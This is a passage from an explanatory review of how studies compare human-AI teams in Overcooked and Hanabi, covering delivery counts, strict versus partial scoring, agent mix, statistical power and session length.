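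The human pairs improved steadily over the 20 episodes. Teams of a person and the agent delivered about the same number of dishes throughout, and far fewer than two copies of the agent did, but the person's share of the deliveries grew. McDonald and Gonzalez think the people playing with the agent were probably improving too, but that this didn't show in the score because the agent could already do most of the work alone.

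Delivery counts only partly show how two cooks divided the work. If one cook handles all the onions and the other does the rest, the second cook makes every delivery but performs only three of the nine interactions a standard soup takes. A person whose share of deliveries rises may be doing more of the work, or may have switched from carrying onions to carrying dishes. McDonald and Gonzalez observed that people seemed to prefer delivering, even though this did not raise the score.

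Researchers could distinguish these explanations by counting all nine interactions for each soup. They could also pair the agent with a partner that stands still and count the soups the agent delivers. If it delivers as many as it does with a person, the person added nothing to the score, even if she carried many dishes.

### How the scoring of lost games changes the result

In Hanabi, a study's conclusion can depend on how it scores a team that loses all its lives. Strict scoring follows the official rules and gives the team zero, while partial scoring lets it keep its points.

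Suppose a cautious team always scores 12, while a bold team scores 20 in half of its games and loses the other half after playing 14 cards. The bold team averages 17 points under partial scoring and 10 under strict scoring, so it beats the cautious team only under partial scoring.

Fukushima and colleagues calculated both scores for their three collections of two-player games:

| Average score | Human pairs | People with AI partners | Rule-based AI pairs |
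|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scoring | 18.5 | 7.2 | 10.7 |
| Partial scoring | 20.3 | 12.1 | 11.7 |

Under strict scoring, people with AI partners scored 3.5 points lower than the AI pairs. Under partial scoring, they scored 0.4 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero (95% confidence interval −1.0 to +1.7). The two results differ mainly because people and their AI partners lost all their lives in 57.4% of games, compared with 26.0% for the AI pairs.

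Even the tie under partial scoring depends on which agents the researchers included. Flawed, the agent that plays cards with as little as a 25% chance of fitting, took part in 13 of the 49 AI pairings, or 1,300 of the 4,900 games. About 98% of those games were losses, and the AI pairs lost no games without Flawed. The other 3,600 games therefore have the same average under both rules, about 14.5 points, which is more than people with AI partners scored under either.

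The average for people also combines games with very different partners. Under strict scoring, people averaged 2.9 points with Outer and 12.1 with Intentional. A different mix of agents could have reversed the comparison with the AI pairs, so neither pair of averages shows whether people or programs make better partners in general.

The scoring rule can also affect how people play. Suppose a team has 18 points, one life and one turn left, and the player holds a card with a 60% chance of fitting. Under partial scoring, she should play it, because that raises the expected score to 18.6. Under strict scoring, playing it would lower the expected score to 0.6 × 19 = 11.4, so she should do something else. Researchers can recalculate the scores of recorded games under another rule, but they can't tell from the recordings how people would have played under it.

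### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison needs enough games to detect a realistic difference. To have an 80% chance of finding a true difference of Δ points at the usual 0.05 significance level, a study in which each person plays one game needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

people per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In Fukushima and colleagues' collection of games between people and AI, σ was 8.5 points under strict scoring. Detecting a difference of 4 points would take about 71 people per agent, and detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 283.

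Siu and colleagues' 29 participants played a total of 87 games with each agent. If those games had been independent and the scores had varied as much as in that collection, the study could have reliably detected only differences of about 3.6 points or more. Its result therefore doesn't rule out that one agent was a few points better. The preference for SmartBot is more convincing because it was consistent across seven questions.

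Giving both agents the same deck shuffles reduces the effect of luck. Hu and colleagues did this when they tested Other-Play with people, but Siu and colleagues point out that the test used only two shuffles and so covered a small part of the game. Siu and colleagues did not control the shuffles in their own study, which gave them more variety but also more noise. A larger set of matched shuffles would add variety while still reducing noise.

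To draw conclusions about a training method, researchers should also test several agents trained with it. Otherwise, people may be reacting to one agent's odd habits.

The study should include enough novices and experts to report their results separately. In Hu and colleagues' test of piKL3, human experts played very well with other experts but much less well with novices, so an average over all participants depends on the mix of skill levels. Individual skill is hard to measure because Hanabi gives only a team score. Siu and colleagues relied on people's ratings of their own experience, but they could instead have had everyone play a few games with the same partner first.

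Finally, people need time to get to know an agent. Participants played two games with each partner in Attig and colleagues' study and three with each agent in Siu and colleagues'. Attig and colleagues acknowledge that sessions this short can't show how cooperation develops in a long partnership. A strange convention may frustrate people at first but become useful once they have learned it, and an agent that makes a good first impression may become annoying if it never adapts. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the questionnaires over many sessions and let people choose which agent to play with next.
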